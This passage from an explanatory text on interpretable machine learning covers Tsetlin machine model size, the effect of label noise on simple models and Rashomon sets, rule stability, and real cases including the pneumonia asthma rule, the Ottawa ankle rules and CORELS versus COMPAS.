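Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothes. The best earlier Tsetlin machine had reached 93.0% accuracy on it with 8,000 clauses per class. Hnilov reached 93.2% with 20 clauses per class and 92.2% with only two. A version with 8,000 clauses per class that was also trained on slightly altered images reached 94.7%.

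These clauses still look like AND conditions on paper, but they no longer work that way. When a strict clause votes, the reader knows that all its literals are true. If a partial clause with 20 literals casts 10 votes, the reader knows only that half of them are true, and there are 184,756 ways to choose which half. The reader also has to check every literal instead of stopping at the first false one.

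A partial clause does the same calculation as a common type of unit in neural networks. It counts the true literals, subtracts a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. In the first row of the table, 85 literals are true and the constant is 50, which gives 35. The only difference is that a network's weights can be any numbers, while here each feature has a weight of 1, 0, or −1 (for a negated literal). A partial clause is simpler than an ordinary network unit because its weights are whole numbers, not because it uses logic.

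Counting clauses also exaggerates how much shorter the model has become. The limit on literals per clause was 30 in the version with 8,000 clauses per class, 200 in the version with 20, and 1,200 in the version with two. Going from 8,000 clauses to 20 cuts the number of clauses 400-fold, but it cuts the maximum number of literals per class only 60-fold, from 240,000 to 4,000. The literals refer to edge measurements, which fixed filters compute from each image before training, rather than to raw pixels. A literal therefore means something like "there is an edge of this kind at this point".

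The film-review model is much closer to something a person could use. It has one clause for each class, each with a limit of 64 literals about words and short phrases. The limit restricts only Type I feedback, so a clause could end up somewhat longer. If both clauses keep to the limit, each counts its true literals, so the model works as two checklists and its prediction depends on which has more ticks. This resembles the point-scoring systems that Rudin accepts alongside rules, although it has many more items than she would recommend. It is probably the only model in the results table that would fit on one printed page. Hnilov measured its accuracy, speed and memory use, but not whether people understand it.

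Partial matching may not have been necessary for this task, because Hnilov's machine with 100 strict, weighted clauses also reached 90.2% on the same reviews. Thambawita and colleagues used 20,000 clauses, 200 times as many, to reach 88.3%. The experiments also used different features, since Hnilov's included phrases of up to four words and Thambawita's only single words and pairs. Still, the thousands of clauses in standard settings may be due more to habit than to the difficulty of the task. Hnilov's 100 clauses had no length limit, so individual clauses could be hard to read.

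### Reading one prediction, or a map

Tsetlin machine researchers acknowledge the problem of size. Halenka, Granmo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines*, write that "large datasets typically yield hundreds or thousands of clauses, making manual inspection intractable". Shende and colleagues add that explaining a prediction from individual clauses requires considering how they interact. Both papers offer ways to interpret the machine without reading every clause.

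One way is to look only at the clauses that are true for a particular input. The film-review machine by Berge and colleagues had T = 80, so a confident prediction rests on at least 80 true clauses. That is a small fraction of 20,000, but it is still a lot to read for one film review.

For images, Shende and colleagues combine the true clauses that support the predicted class into a single picture. Their program multiplies each clause's pixels by the clause's weight and adds them to a blank image at every position where the clause matched. In the pictures of digits, red marks pixels that the clauses required to be bright, and blue marks pixels required to be dark. The picture is built from the literals that the machine actually used, whereas similar maps for neural networks usually come from a separate method that estimates which regions mattered. It can also show the pattern itself, such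 as the outline of a mouth, as well as its location.

The map leaves out the clauses that voted against the class. Like the importance scores of Blakely and Granmo, it also doesn't show how the clauses combine their literals, so a reader can't tell which pixels belong together.

A map of everything the machine has learned about a class is harder to make, because a convolutional clause can match in many places. Shende and colleagues record where each clause matched during training and spread its pixels over those places in proportion. They describe the result as an approximation. On a set of celebrity faces, the maps for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" looked almost the same, which suggests that the machine treats the two labels as nearly the same.

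Halenka and colleagues compared 23 ways of ranking features by importance, some based on the clauses and some not. To test each ranking, they removed or scrambled its top features and measured how much worse newly trained machines performed. One of the best rankings came from a chi-squared test, which measures how strongly each feature is associated with the classes and doesn't use the trained machine. A ranking can therefore score well without revealing anything about the clauses. The researchers also drew the rankings for images of digits as maps and judged by eye that the ones based on clauses were easiest to understand.

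## Noise in the data

Short rule sets came within a few points of neural networks on loan data, while Tsetlin machines fell far behind neural networks on photographs. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes such differences to noise. Whether a photograph shows a chair is settled by the image itself, but of two people with identical loan applications, one may repay and the other default. Noise limits how well any model can predict, so in her view added complexity helps little when data are noisy.

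### Wrong labels, wrong inputs and chance

*Label noise* means that the recorded class is wrong, for example because a clerk entered "defaulted" for a customer who repaid. *Feature noise* means that an input is wrong, such as a mistyped income or a blurred image. Some outcomes are also unpredictable by nature. Two applicants may have identical files, but one repays and the other loses her job and defaults. Both labels are correct, but no rule based on the files can predict both.

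Label noise and unpredictable outcomes look alike in training data because in both cases the same inputs come with different labels. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) treat both as noise in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, and cite reports that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are noisy.

### What one wrong label can do

The loan policy from the first section needs three literals: deny if (past default) OR (NOT employed AND high debt). Suppose the lender's file has one applicant of each of the eight possible kinds, and a clerk has recorded one refusal as an approval. The applicant was employed, with low debt and a past default. A learner that insists on fitting every case can no longer use "past default" as a clause. The shortest DNF formula that fits is now:

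> Deny if (past default AND NOT employed) OR (past default AND high debt) OR (NOT employed AND high debt).

One wrong label has doubled the number of literals, and the formula will approve every future applicant of that kind. The formula also looks like a sensible policy of refusing anyone with at least two of three problems, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a clerical error.

If the file contained a second applicant of the same kind with the correct label, no formula could fit both. Given more features, an exact learner would make a rule out of some detail that separates the two, such as a postcode.

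Pruning deals with this by testing each rule on cases that the learner didn't use to grow it. A condition that only accommodates one clerk's mistake doesn't help on those cases. A penalty on the number of rules has a similar effect. In the CORELS example with 1,000 applicants, an additional rule had to remove more than ten errors, so a single wrong label couldn't justify adding one. Semenova and colleagues flipped labels in four real datasets and chose the depth of a decision tree by its accuracy on held-out cases. The best depth fell as the noise increased.

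One bad clause can make a whole DNF formula wrong for a case, but in a Tsetlin machine, other clauses can outvote it. Training is also gradual, because a wrong label moves a literal's counter by at most one step. If a clause includes literals with counters above 100, a literal at 130 leaves the clause only after 30 more steps down than up.

Pruning and voting both rely on the mistakes being scattered. If the clerk wrongly records most employed applicants with a past default as approved, the held-out cases contain the same mistake, so pruning keeps the faulty rule and most of the votes repeat it.

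### The noisy XOR experiment

Granmo tested the Tsetlin machine on a very noisy version of the hallway light. Each of 10,000 examples had twelve yes/no features, of which two were the switches and ten were random. Granmo flipped 40% of the labels, trained each model on half of the examples, and tested it on the other half with the correct labels. These are the results of 100 runs:

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst run | Best run |
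|---|---|---|---|
| Tsetlin machine, 20 clauses | 99.3% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Neural network | 95.4% | 88.2% | 99.9% |
| Support vector machine | 58.0% | 55.4% | 66.5% |
| Logistic regression | 49.8% | 41.1% | 53.1% |

Logistic regression does no better than guessing because it adds up the separate effect of each feature, and neither switch has an effect on its own. A program that memorised the training labels would do little better. It would be right about 58% of the time, because twelve features allow 4,096 different inputs and most training inputs occur only once or twice. When Granmo varied the number of examples between 1,000 and 20,000, the Tsetlin machine's lead over the network was larger with less data.

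This is a good result, but the task suits the machine. Four clauses of two literals each can express the whole pattern. The wrong labels are spread evenly, so each combination of the switches has about 750 correct training labels and 500 wrong ones, a clear majority. A program could try all 66 pairs of features and predict the majority label for each combination of their values. The right pair would match about 60% of the training labels and any other pair about 51%, so the program would almost certainly identify the right pair. Real data may contain patterns that need many more clauses, and its mistakes may be concentrated in one group.

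The comparison has other weaknesses. Granmo chose s = 3.9 based on accuracy on this same task, and the competitors included no decision tree or other rule learner. The neural network was a plain multilayer network. Semenova and colleagues mention several techniques for training networks on noisy labels, such as error measures that are less sensitive to wrong labels, an extra variable for each training example, and stopping training early. A network trained with one of these might well close a four-point gap.

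Noise can also make clauses less definite. In *The Probabilistic Tsetlin Machine*, Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2024) replaced each literal's counter with a probability for each state the counter could be in. They trained four clauses on XOR without the irrelevant features. With clean labels, each clause clearly included two literals and excluded the others. With 30% of the labels flipped, the right literals were still more probable, but others also had some chance of inclusion. Their machine samples the included literals again for every prediction, so a reader gets a probability for each literal instead of a fixed clause.

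An ordinary Tsetlin machine outputs fixed clauses, but when the training data are noisy, those clauses only show the machine's state when training stopped. Once the vote sum for a pattern reaches the threshold T, correctly labelled examples of that pattern produce no more feedback. A mislabelled example then gives feedback to every clause with probability 1, so the machine never reaches a stable state.

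### Corrupted inputs

Sharma and colleagues tested whether switching off random clauses during training makes a Tsetlin machine less sensitive to feature noise. They trained on clean data and altered only the test inputs. In about half of the test sentences from film reviews, they replaced one word with its closest synonym, such as "magnificent" with "splendid". Accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points for the standard machine, about 1.6 for the machine trained with clauses switched off, and 1.8 for a neural network.

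For handwritten digits, they applied one of 15 corruptions, including blur, rotation and fog, to about half of the test images:

| Model | Clean images | Half corrupted | Implied accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard machine | 99.3% | 88.1% | 77% |
| With dropped clauses | 99.5% | 91.8% | 84% |
| Binarised neural network | 98.3% | 85.5% | 73% |

Dropping clauses clearly helps here. The lead over the network is less informative, because binarised networks, whose weights and signals can take only two values, are not the strongest kind. The training labels were clean, so the experiment did not test the effect of label noise.

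### How noise shrinks a gap in accuracy

Granmo could test on correct labels because he had made the data himself. With real data, the test labels are usually as noisy as the training labels. Let *a* be the share of cases that a model gets right according to the true labels, and let *d* be the share of labels flipped at random. The model agrees with a noisy label if it is right and the label is intact, or if it is wrong and the label is flipped. Its score is therefore

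> a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d = d + (1 − 2d)a.

For d = 0.4 this is 0.4 + 0.2a, so even a perfect model would score only 60%. The Tsetlin machine would score 59.9% and the neural network 59.1%, shrinking the gap from 3.9 points to 0.78. On 500 test cases that is a difference of about four correct answers, so chance could easily reverse the ranking.

The meaning of the smaller gap depends on the kind of noise. If clerks mislabelled 40% of the cases, the Tsetlin machine is still almost four points better at predicting the correct labels, but the gap looks smaller because the test labels are noisy. If the outcomes themselves are unpredictable, *a* is the share of cases in which a model picks the more likely outcome. The full difference in how often the two models predict people's outcomes correctly is then 0.78 points, and no cleaner test exists.

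### From noise to simple models

If "good" means within one percentage point of the best score, both models are good on the noisy labels, but only the Tsetlin machine is good on the clean ones. The Rashomon set is the collection of good models in this sense. Formally, a model belongs to it if

> its error on the training data ≤ the lowest error of any model in the class + θ,

where θ is the tolerance, here 0.01. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. By the flip-rate formula, a tolerance of one point at d = 0.4 admits models that are up to five points less accurate on the true labels.

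Semenova and colleagues argue that noise leads to simple models in four steps:

1. **Noise makes errors more variable.** If a model's error rate is e, the variance of its errors is e(1 − e). For a model with a true error rate of 5%, this is 0.048. With 40% of the labels flipped, the error rate becomes 41% and the variance 0.24, about five times as high.
2. **Training error becomes a worse guide to new cases.** Semenova and colleagues derive a limit on the difference between the two. Its main term grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it more than doubles.
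3. **The analyst switches to simpler models.** Tests on held-out cases reveal the problem, and a competent analyst responds by limiting the model's complexity.
4. **A larger share of the simpler models is good.** The Rashomon ratio fell as decision trees grew from one level to seven on 14 datasets, and as linear models used more features on six.

The argument is that when so many models are good, some even simpler ones are probably among them. In a more direct test on 12 datasets, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels and found that the number of good trees with at most four levels rose, on average, with noise.

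The claim that a large Rashomon set contains simple models comes from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, and that the simple models are a random sample of them all. Then 526 simple models are enough to give a 99% probability that the best of them does nearly as well as the best complex model. If only 0.1% are good, 5,156 are needed. Simple models aren't actually a random sample, and the researchers call this case artificial.

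### Where the argument fails

A more realistic theorem in the 2019 paper requires that every good complex model have a simple model close to it, and that the measure of error be smooth, so that models close to each other have similar errors. The simple models may be far from every good model if they are all clustered in one part of the space. Even a simple model close to a good one may be bad if the error can jump. Plain accuracy can jump, since a tiny change to a model can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

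The first condition fails on the noisy XOR data. Logistic regression is a simple model, and 40% of the labels were wrong, yet on noisy test labels it would still trail the Tsetlin machine by about ten percentage points. It adds up the separate effects of the inputs, and no such sum comes close to XOR, however much noise there is. Similarly, a handful of rules can't closely follow a diagonal boundary. Noise makes small differences in accuracy unimportant, but the difference can remain large when a model can't fit the underlying pattern.

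The 2023 theorems also have conditions. The main result on variance assumes that every label has the same chance, below one half, of being flipped, and that some model does better than guessing. Semenova and colleagues also prove versions for noise that varies between groups or is concentrated near the boundary between classes. The result on trees requires yes/no features, fully grown trees, a clear majority at every endpoint of every good tree, and enough useless features. Step 3 describes good practice and isn't a theorem. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

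Noise isn't necessary for simple models to do well, either. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that almost every method is accurate on the MNIST digits, which have hardly any noise. It also mentions the case where a complicated function generates the labels without noise, which gives no such reason to expect a simple model to succeed. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) uses a large Rashomon ratio differently, to find accurate models by drawing them at random. If 1% of models are accurate, finding one takes about 100 draws on average.

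Rudin goes further in her 2025 paper, writing that neural networks haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems because they can't. That now looks too strong for tabular data in general, because TabPFN-3.5 has since achieved roughly a tenth less error than boosted trees on a broad benchmark. In August 2026, she told Scallan more cautiously that noise makes it statistically harder to tell simple and complex models apart. Failing to tell two models apart doesn't establish that they are equally good, especially if the noise consists of wrong labels that someone could correct.

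### Equally good rules with different stories

A large Rashomon set helps someone who wants a short model, but it is less useful to someone who reads the model to learn about the world. Rudin quotes Breiman's example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks but lead to different conclusions about how nature works.

The same can happen to the lender. If most people with a past default also have many credit cards, "IF past default THEN deny" and "IF more than four credit cards THEN deny" may be about equally accurate. Each rule describes its own model exactly, but a rejected applicant would get different advice from each, and neither shows why people fail to repay.

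Good models can also disagree about individuals, and they can disagree more when the data is noisy. Two models with 5% error rates can disagree on at most 10% of cases, while two with 30% error rates can disagree on up to 60%. In the experiment with flipped labels, the average disagreement between good trees increased with noise on most datasets. Whether an applicant gets a loan may therefore depend on which of several equally defensible rule sets the lender chose.

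One response is to examine the whole set of good models. *VAR* (2025) notes that the usual measures of a feature's importance rely on a single model. Rudin told Scallan that the full set shows which features matter in every good model, in only some, or in none. Programs can now list all the good sparse decision trees for a dataset, which gives small logical models an advantage here, although the list may be much too long to read.

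### Whether the rules survive new data

A lender who retrains a model every year will want to know whether the rules stay the same. Bénard and colleagues, who developed SIRUS, regard stability as a requirement for interpretability, alongside simplicity and accuracy. They measure it as

> 2 × (number of rules that two models share) ÷ (total number of rules in both).

To measure stability, Bénard and colleagues split a dataset into ten parts and train ten models, leaving out a different part each time. For each pair of models, they divide twice the number of shared rules by the total number of rules in the two models, then average over all pairs. If one model has six rules, another has eight, and they share five, the stability is 10/14, or 0.71. This is a mild test, because any two models share eight-ninths of their training cases.

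They also divide every numeric feature into ten ranges beforehand. Without this step, "age below 41.5" and "age below 42" would count as different rules, and two trees grown on numeric data would almost never share a rule.

The numbers below are averages of their results over 19 datasets (18 for Bayesian Rule Lists, which selects a decision list from patterns mined in the data). The ranking error is the chance that a model ranks a random pair of cases from different classes in the wrong order.

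| Method | Rules | Stability | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 5 | 0.34 | 19% |
| Single decision tree | 9 | 0.51 | 19% |
| Bayesian Rule Lists | 6 | 0.66 | 19% |
| RuleFit (weighted rules from boosted trees) | 23 | 0.32 | 11% |
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Random forest | – | – | 9% |

RIPPER learns the shortest rule sets, but about two-thirds of its rules change when a small part of the data changes. On a German credit dataset, it learned three rules on average, with a stability of 0.22. Its rules were much more stable on datasets where it made almost no errors, with a stability of 0.84 for classifying mushrooms and 0.74 for a chess endgame. On the four datasets with the highest ranking errors, stability was between 0.09 and 0.22. This fits the idea that noise produces many interchangeable rule sets, though those four datasets are also much smaller than the mushroom and chess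 datasets.

SIRUS achieves stability by growing roughly ten times as many trees as an ordinary random forest and keeping only the rules that occur in a large enough share of them. Bénard and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it will select the same rules every time if it has enough data. The drawback is a longer model whose predictions are averages. Always selecting the same rules also only determines which of the good models the reader sees, and doesn't make the others less accurate.

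The measure can also make models look more different than they are. It compares the wording of rules, not their predictions, so it would give a stability of zero to the five-rule list and the two-rule decision set from the section on proofs, even though they are equivalent. A lender whose rules change after retraining should therefore check how many applicants would get a different decision.

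## Reports from medicine, criminal justice and engineering

Hospitals, courts and power companies have had to decide whether to rely on models whose mistakes could harm patients, defendants or equipment, a risk absent from benchmarks and reading experiments. Some of the people involved have published accounts of what happened. Most of these accounts cover a single project, with no comparison group using a different kind of model.

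### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression. On another, with 14,199 patients of whom 11% died, the network's lead was only about two percentage points.

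The team also trained a rule learner. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them was:

> IF asthma THEN lower risk of death

Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the team asked them about the rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017). People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care.

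A hypothetical example shows how the rule can be both true and dangerous. Suppose 20% of asthmatics would die with ordinary care, 8% die with intensive care, and 11% of other patients die. The records show only the 8% death rate for asthmatics, so the rule describes them correctly. But a hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would expose them to a risk of 20% or more. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating costs could use the same rule safely, because it needs to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get.

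Testing the model on held-out patients couldn't have revealed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so rating asthmatics as low-risk would have improved the model's score.

The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned other such patterns that nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

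The project chose logistic regression instead of the rules. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct it by changing one weight. The case therefore supports readable models in general, including those not built from logical rules.

The asthma case is also weaker evidence about the network than its fame suggests. The researchers inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern, because the rule learner had found it in similar data. They could have tested this by running the network on the same patients twice, once with asthma recorded as present and once as absent. This test doesn't require access to the network's internals, but someone has to think of checking asthma first, and the rule gave the researchers a reason to do so.

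The learned rules gave the team no reason to consider chest pain or heart disease. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the 14,199 patients. It ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression (85.8% against 84.3%), and its curves showed that a history of chest pain also went with a lower risk of death. Caruana later reported the same for heart disease. Earlier or more aggressive care may also explain these patterns. If the team had relied on the rules in the 1990s and corrected the network only for asthma, it would probably have missed the other errors. A short rule set can expose a problem in the data, but it leaves out many patterns that a more accurate model may have learned.

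### Rules that leave out their reasons

The asthma rule had no author to explain what it meant. Even when experts write the rules, readers may not learn the reasons behind them. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred hand-written IF–THEN rules to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It could justify its advice by listing the rules it had applied.

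William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he concluded that the rules left out much of the knowledge that had gone into them. One rule is to avoid giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug builds up in growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently, but the rule includes only the drug and the age. A student who knows only the rule can apply it perfectly but can't judge whether to break it when a child's life is in danger and no other drug is available.

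Another rule linked alcoholism to a particular cause of meningitis, but only for patients over 17. The age limit was there mainly to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a reader would naturally take it for a medical fact about the disease.

The people who wrote MYCIN's rules knew these reasons and could have written them down. A learning algorithm has no reasons to record, so someone has to work out an explanation for a learned rule afterwards, as the doctors did for the asthma rule. Their explanation was plausible, but nothing in the rule confirmed it.

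### Ankle and neck injuries

Doctors also use short rules that researchers have derived from patient data. About 15% of people who come to hospital with an ankle injury have a significant fracture, but hospitals used to X-ray almost all of them, as *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* explains. In 1992, Ian Stiell and colleagues in Canada developed the Ottawa ankle rules to identify patients who don't need an X-ray. Queen's University's *Ottawa Ankle Rules* lists one question about the patient's history and four findings from the examination. In simplified form, the policy is a DNF formula with five clauses of one literal each:

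> X-ray if (unable to bear weight) OR (tender at point 1) OR (tender at point 2) OR (tender at point 3) OR (tender at point 4).

As with the lender's formula for refusals, one true clause is enough to explain an X-ray, but deciding against one means checking all five.

The ankle rules have a *sensitivity* of 99.4%, meaning that they call for an X-ray in 99.4% of patients with a fracture (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023, *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*). Among 1,000 patients with 150 fractures, they would miss about one. The study in Iran cites a 26.4% reduction in X-rays. With that reduction, a hospital that used to X-ray all 1,000 patients would X-ray about 736, and roughly four out of five of those would have no fracture. The rules avoid missing fractures by allowing many unnecessary X-rays. In *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa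 ankle rules for use of radiography*, doctors with varying amounts of experience ordered fewer X-rays without missing more fractures.

The Canadian C-spine rule does the same job for neck injuries. It works more like a decision list, because the doctor first looks for danger signs, such as an age of 65 or over, and only asks the patient to turn their head if there are none and it seems safe. Kharel and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of this rule, the ankle rules and three others. The percentages for clinicians and patients below are medians across studies:

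| | C-spine rule | Ankle rules | Knee rules | CT head rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99–100% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99–100% |
| Clinicians who know the rule | 84% | 71% | 18% | 42% |
| Clinicians who say they use it | 56% | 57% | 18% | 28% |
| Patients whose notes suggest its use | 71% | 59% | 58% | 53% |

All four rules are short and highly sensitive, but clinicians know some of them far better than others. In the two studies of awareness of the knee rules, only 5% and 31% of clinicians had heard of them. The last row probably overstates use, because a careful doctor may record the same signs in an injured knee without having heard of the rule. The samples also differ from row to row, and in 15 of the 39 studies the participants weren't representative of the group they came from.

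Doctors can also know and use a rule without remembering exactly what is in it. *Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules* (Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues, 2004) reports a 2003 survey of Canadian emergency physicians, of whom 261 replied. All but one were familiar with the ankle rules, and 90% of those said they used them always or most of the time when the rules applied. But when the researchers mixed the five components with five plausible alternatives, only 31% picked exactly the right ones.

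Two decades later, a survey of 74 doctors in Riyadh found a similar gap. JUCM's *Physicians May Not Recall OAR Clinical Criteria For Ankle Injuries* reports that 95.9% were familiar with the rules, but only 56.8% recognised tenderness at the back of the outer ankle bone as a criterion, and 32.4% recognised the same sign on the inner side.

The list has only five conditions, and each is easy to understand. In the laboratory studies, readers usually had the rules in front of them, but a doctor at a bedside may be working from memory. A doctor who leaves out a criterion or adds one is using a different classifier, and the sensitivity of 99.4% doesn't apply to it.

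Showing clinicians the rule when they need it seems to increase its use. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies*, a 2024 review, describes a trial in Boston in which use of the ankle rules rose from 62% to 93% with pop-up reminders in the electronic records. The review calls the trial randomised, but it also describes the two groups as patients seen before and after the reminders started, so other changes at the clinic may have contributed. A computer that can show a five-line rule can also show a neural network's output, so the rule's advantage of working without a computer is smaller than it was in 1992.

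Doctors can also easily overrule a rule they can read. In the Canadian survey, 42% of doctors said they based the decision mainly on the rule, another 42% also considered a few other factors, and 15% treated the rule as one factor among many. Brehaut and colleagues suspect that some of these added factors are inappropriate. A doctor who notices something the rule doesn't cover may make a better decision by departing from it, but a survey can't measure how often that happens.

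These studies are the best evidence that short rules work in practice, but they compared the rules with what doctors usually did, not with a neural network.

### A short list and a secret score

American courts use risk scores to help decide on bail and parole. One of them, COMPAS, comes from a private company that keeps the formula secret. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* compares it with this list, which CORELS learned from court records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years:

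1. IF age 18–20 AND male THEN yes
2. ELSE IF age 21–23 AND 2–3 prior crimes THEN yes
3. ELSE IF more than 3 prior crimes THEN yes
4. ELSE no

In ten rounds of testing on held-out cases, CORELS was right for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%. Both varied by almost two percentage points between rounds, so they were about equally accurate. To get a yes or no from COMPAS, the researchers counted a medium or high score, from 5 to 10, as "yes". They trained CORELS on this county's records, which may have given it an advantage over a commercial product designed for many places.

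The tie shows that a secret formula with more than 130 questions did no better on these data than a list that fits on an index card. It is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't known to be one and none of the other eight methods compared was one. Those methods included random forests and boosted trees, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. This fits Rudin's argument that complex models gain little when outcomes are noisy. Both CORELS and COMPAS were wrong about one person in three.

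Because all three rules predict "yes", their order doesn't matter, and any rule that applies is a correct reason for the prediction. Reading the list also turns up an oddity. A 22-year-old woman with three prior crimes gets a "yes", but a 20-year-old woman with the same record gets a "no", because rule 1 covers only men and rule 2 starts at 21. It is hard to think of a good reason for this. When the researchers allowed only age and prior crimes, CORELS found a simpler list:

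1. IF more than 3 prior crimes THEN yes
2. ELSE IF age under 25 AND 2–3 prior crimes THEN yes
3. ELSE no

This list treats the two women alike, and CORELS found it in all ten rounds. Its accuracy was again comparable with COMPAS's, so a court that learned of the oddity could switch to the second list and lose little or no accuracy. A defendant's lawyer couldn't find such an oddity in COMPAS by reading the formula, and would have to compare many people's scores.

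### Fairness when everyone can read the rules

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged a larger share of black people than of white people. It had also missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of black reoffenders. The CORELS lists had almost the same differences, although they don't use race.

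An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a list says "yes" to anyone with more than three prior crimes. In both of two groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and so do 30% of the others, but the groups differ in how many people have long records:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People not flagged | 50 | 80 |
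| Others who reoffend | 15 (30%) | 24 (30%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 55 (36%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 15 of 45 (33%) | 24 of 36 (67%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, which is fair by one reasonable definition. But among people who wouldn't have reoffended, those in group A are almost three times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group, which is unfair by another reasonable definition. Everyone can read this rule and agree on what it does but still disagree about which definition should count.

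The CORELS researchers suggest that differences in age and criminal history could explain ProPublica's findings. On average, Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had 4.4 recorded crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. They conclude that COMPAS isn't necessarily racially biased, as long as a model is allowed to use age and criminal history.

Much of the dispute is about that condition. Court records contain only the crimes that the authorities learned of. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black residents will have longer records for the same behaviour, and their later offences will also be more likely to appear in the data. The rule and the labels used to test it would then be skewed in the same direction, so accuracy on these labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

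The explanation also doesn't show how COMPAS works, because two models can make similar errors for different reasons. The COMPAS questionnaire covers much more than age and criminal record, including whether a parent ever went to jail and how often the person has moved in the past year.

The researchers warn against basing policy on the lists, because they aren't causal and don't account for the different harms of the two kinds of error. Rule 1 doesn't show whether detention, supervision or a job would make a 19-year-old man less likely to reoffend. As in the pneumonia case, people could easily mistake a readable prediction for advice.

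They also used CORELS on stops by the New York police, to predict whether officers would find a weapon. One of the lists predicts a weapon if the reason for the stop was a suspicious object or if the stop took place on the transit system, and otherwise predicts none. Other researchers had proposed a score that gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 point each for a suspicious bulge and for the sights and sounds of crime. Using the CORELS lists, officers would have found at least 40% of the weapons in the data by searching in well under 25% of stops. Using the point score, they would have had to search in more than 30% of stops to find about as many weapons as with the best CORELS list. The data cover only people whom the police had already stopped, and only weapons that they found, so the rules can't show whom the police should have stopped.

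### Manholes in New York

Rudin became interested in simple models while working with Con Edison, which supplies New York City's electricity. She told Scallan that she first tried a black-box method to find weak points in the grid, and that it was "a disaster" because it recommended repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the company's engineers, who helped find errors in the models and the data. After that, she says, the models became much more accurate than the black boxes had ever been.

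*Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012), one of the project's own papers, describes models that ranked the grid's components using features such as age and number of past failures. Most of these models were weighted sums rather than logical rules.

The project's data needed a great deal of work. Dispatchers had typed the notes during emergencies, and "service box" appeared in at least 38 forms. When the team first matched cables to manholes, only about half of the cable records fitted, and corrections raised this to about three-quarters. Some wrong timestamps placed the consequences of a failure before the failure itself, so models trained on those records made perfect predictions by using those consequences.

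One misleading feature was the share of a manhole's cables that were neutral, meaning they normally carry no current. After a serious fire or explosion, crews often replaced cables and added more neutral ones. Because the team had only a recent snapshot of the cables, a high share of neutral cables was often a sign of a past fire and didn't predict a future one. As with the asthma rule, the data reflected how people had responded to the danger. An engineer who sees that a model gives this feature a large weight can explain what is wrong, but a programmer without field experience probably can't.

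The engineers had information about individual manholes as well as the model's weights. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that shows everything known about a given manhole, which the researchers used to remove outliers and features that only seemed predictive. Before the tool existed, a case study of a single manhole took days. Much of what the engineers contributed may therefore have come from looking at individual cases, which they could also have done if a black box had ranked the manholes.

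The final models did predict failures. For a test in the Bronx, the team ranked 27,212 manholes without using data from 2009. Eighteen of the manholes had a serious event that year. Eight of those were in the top tenth of the ranking, where about two would be expected by chance. Two more were in the second tenth, which is no better than chance. These figures are rough because there were only 18 events.

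In 2012, Rudin and colleagues wrote that the choice of algorithm was not the main reason for this success, and that any reasonable algorithm would do well with well-constructed features and labels. If so, a neural network trained on the cleaned data might have been about as accurate. This is compatible with Rudin's later account if the simple models helped mainly by making errors in the data easier to find. But the 2012 paper gives no accuracy figures for the black-box attempt, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from cleaner data.

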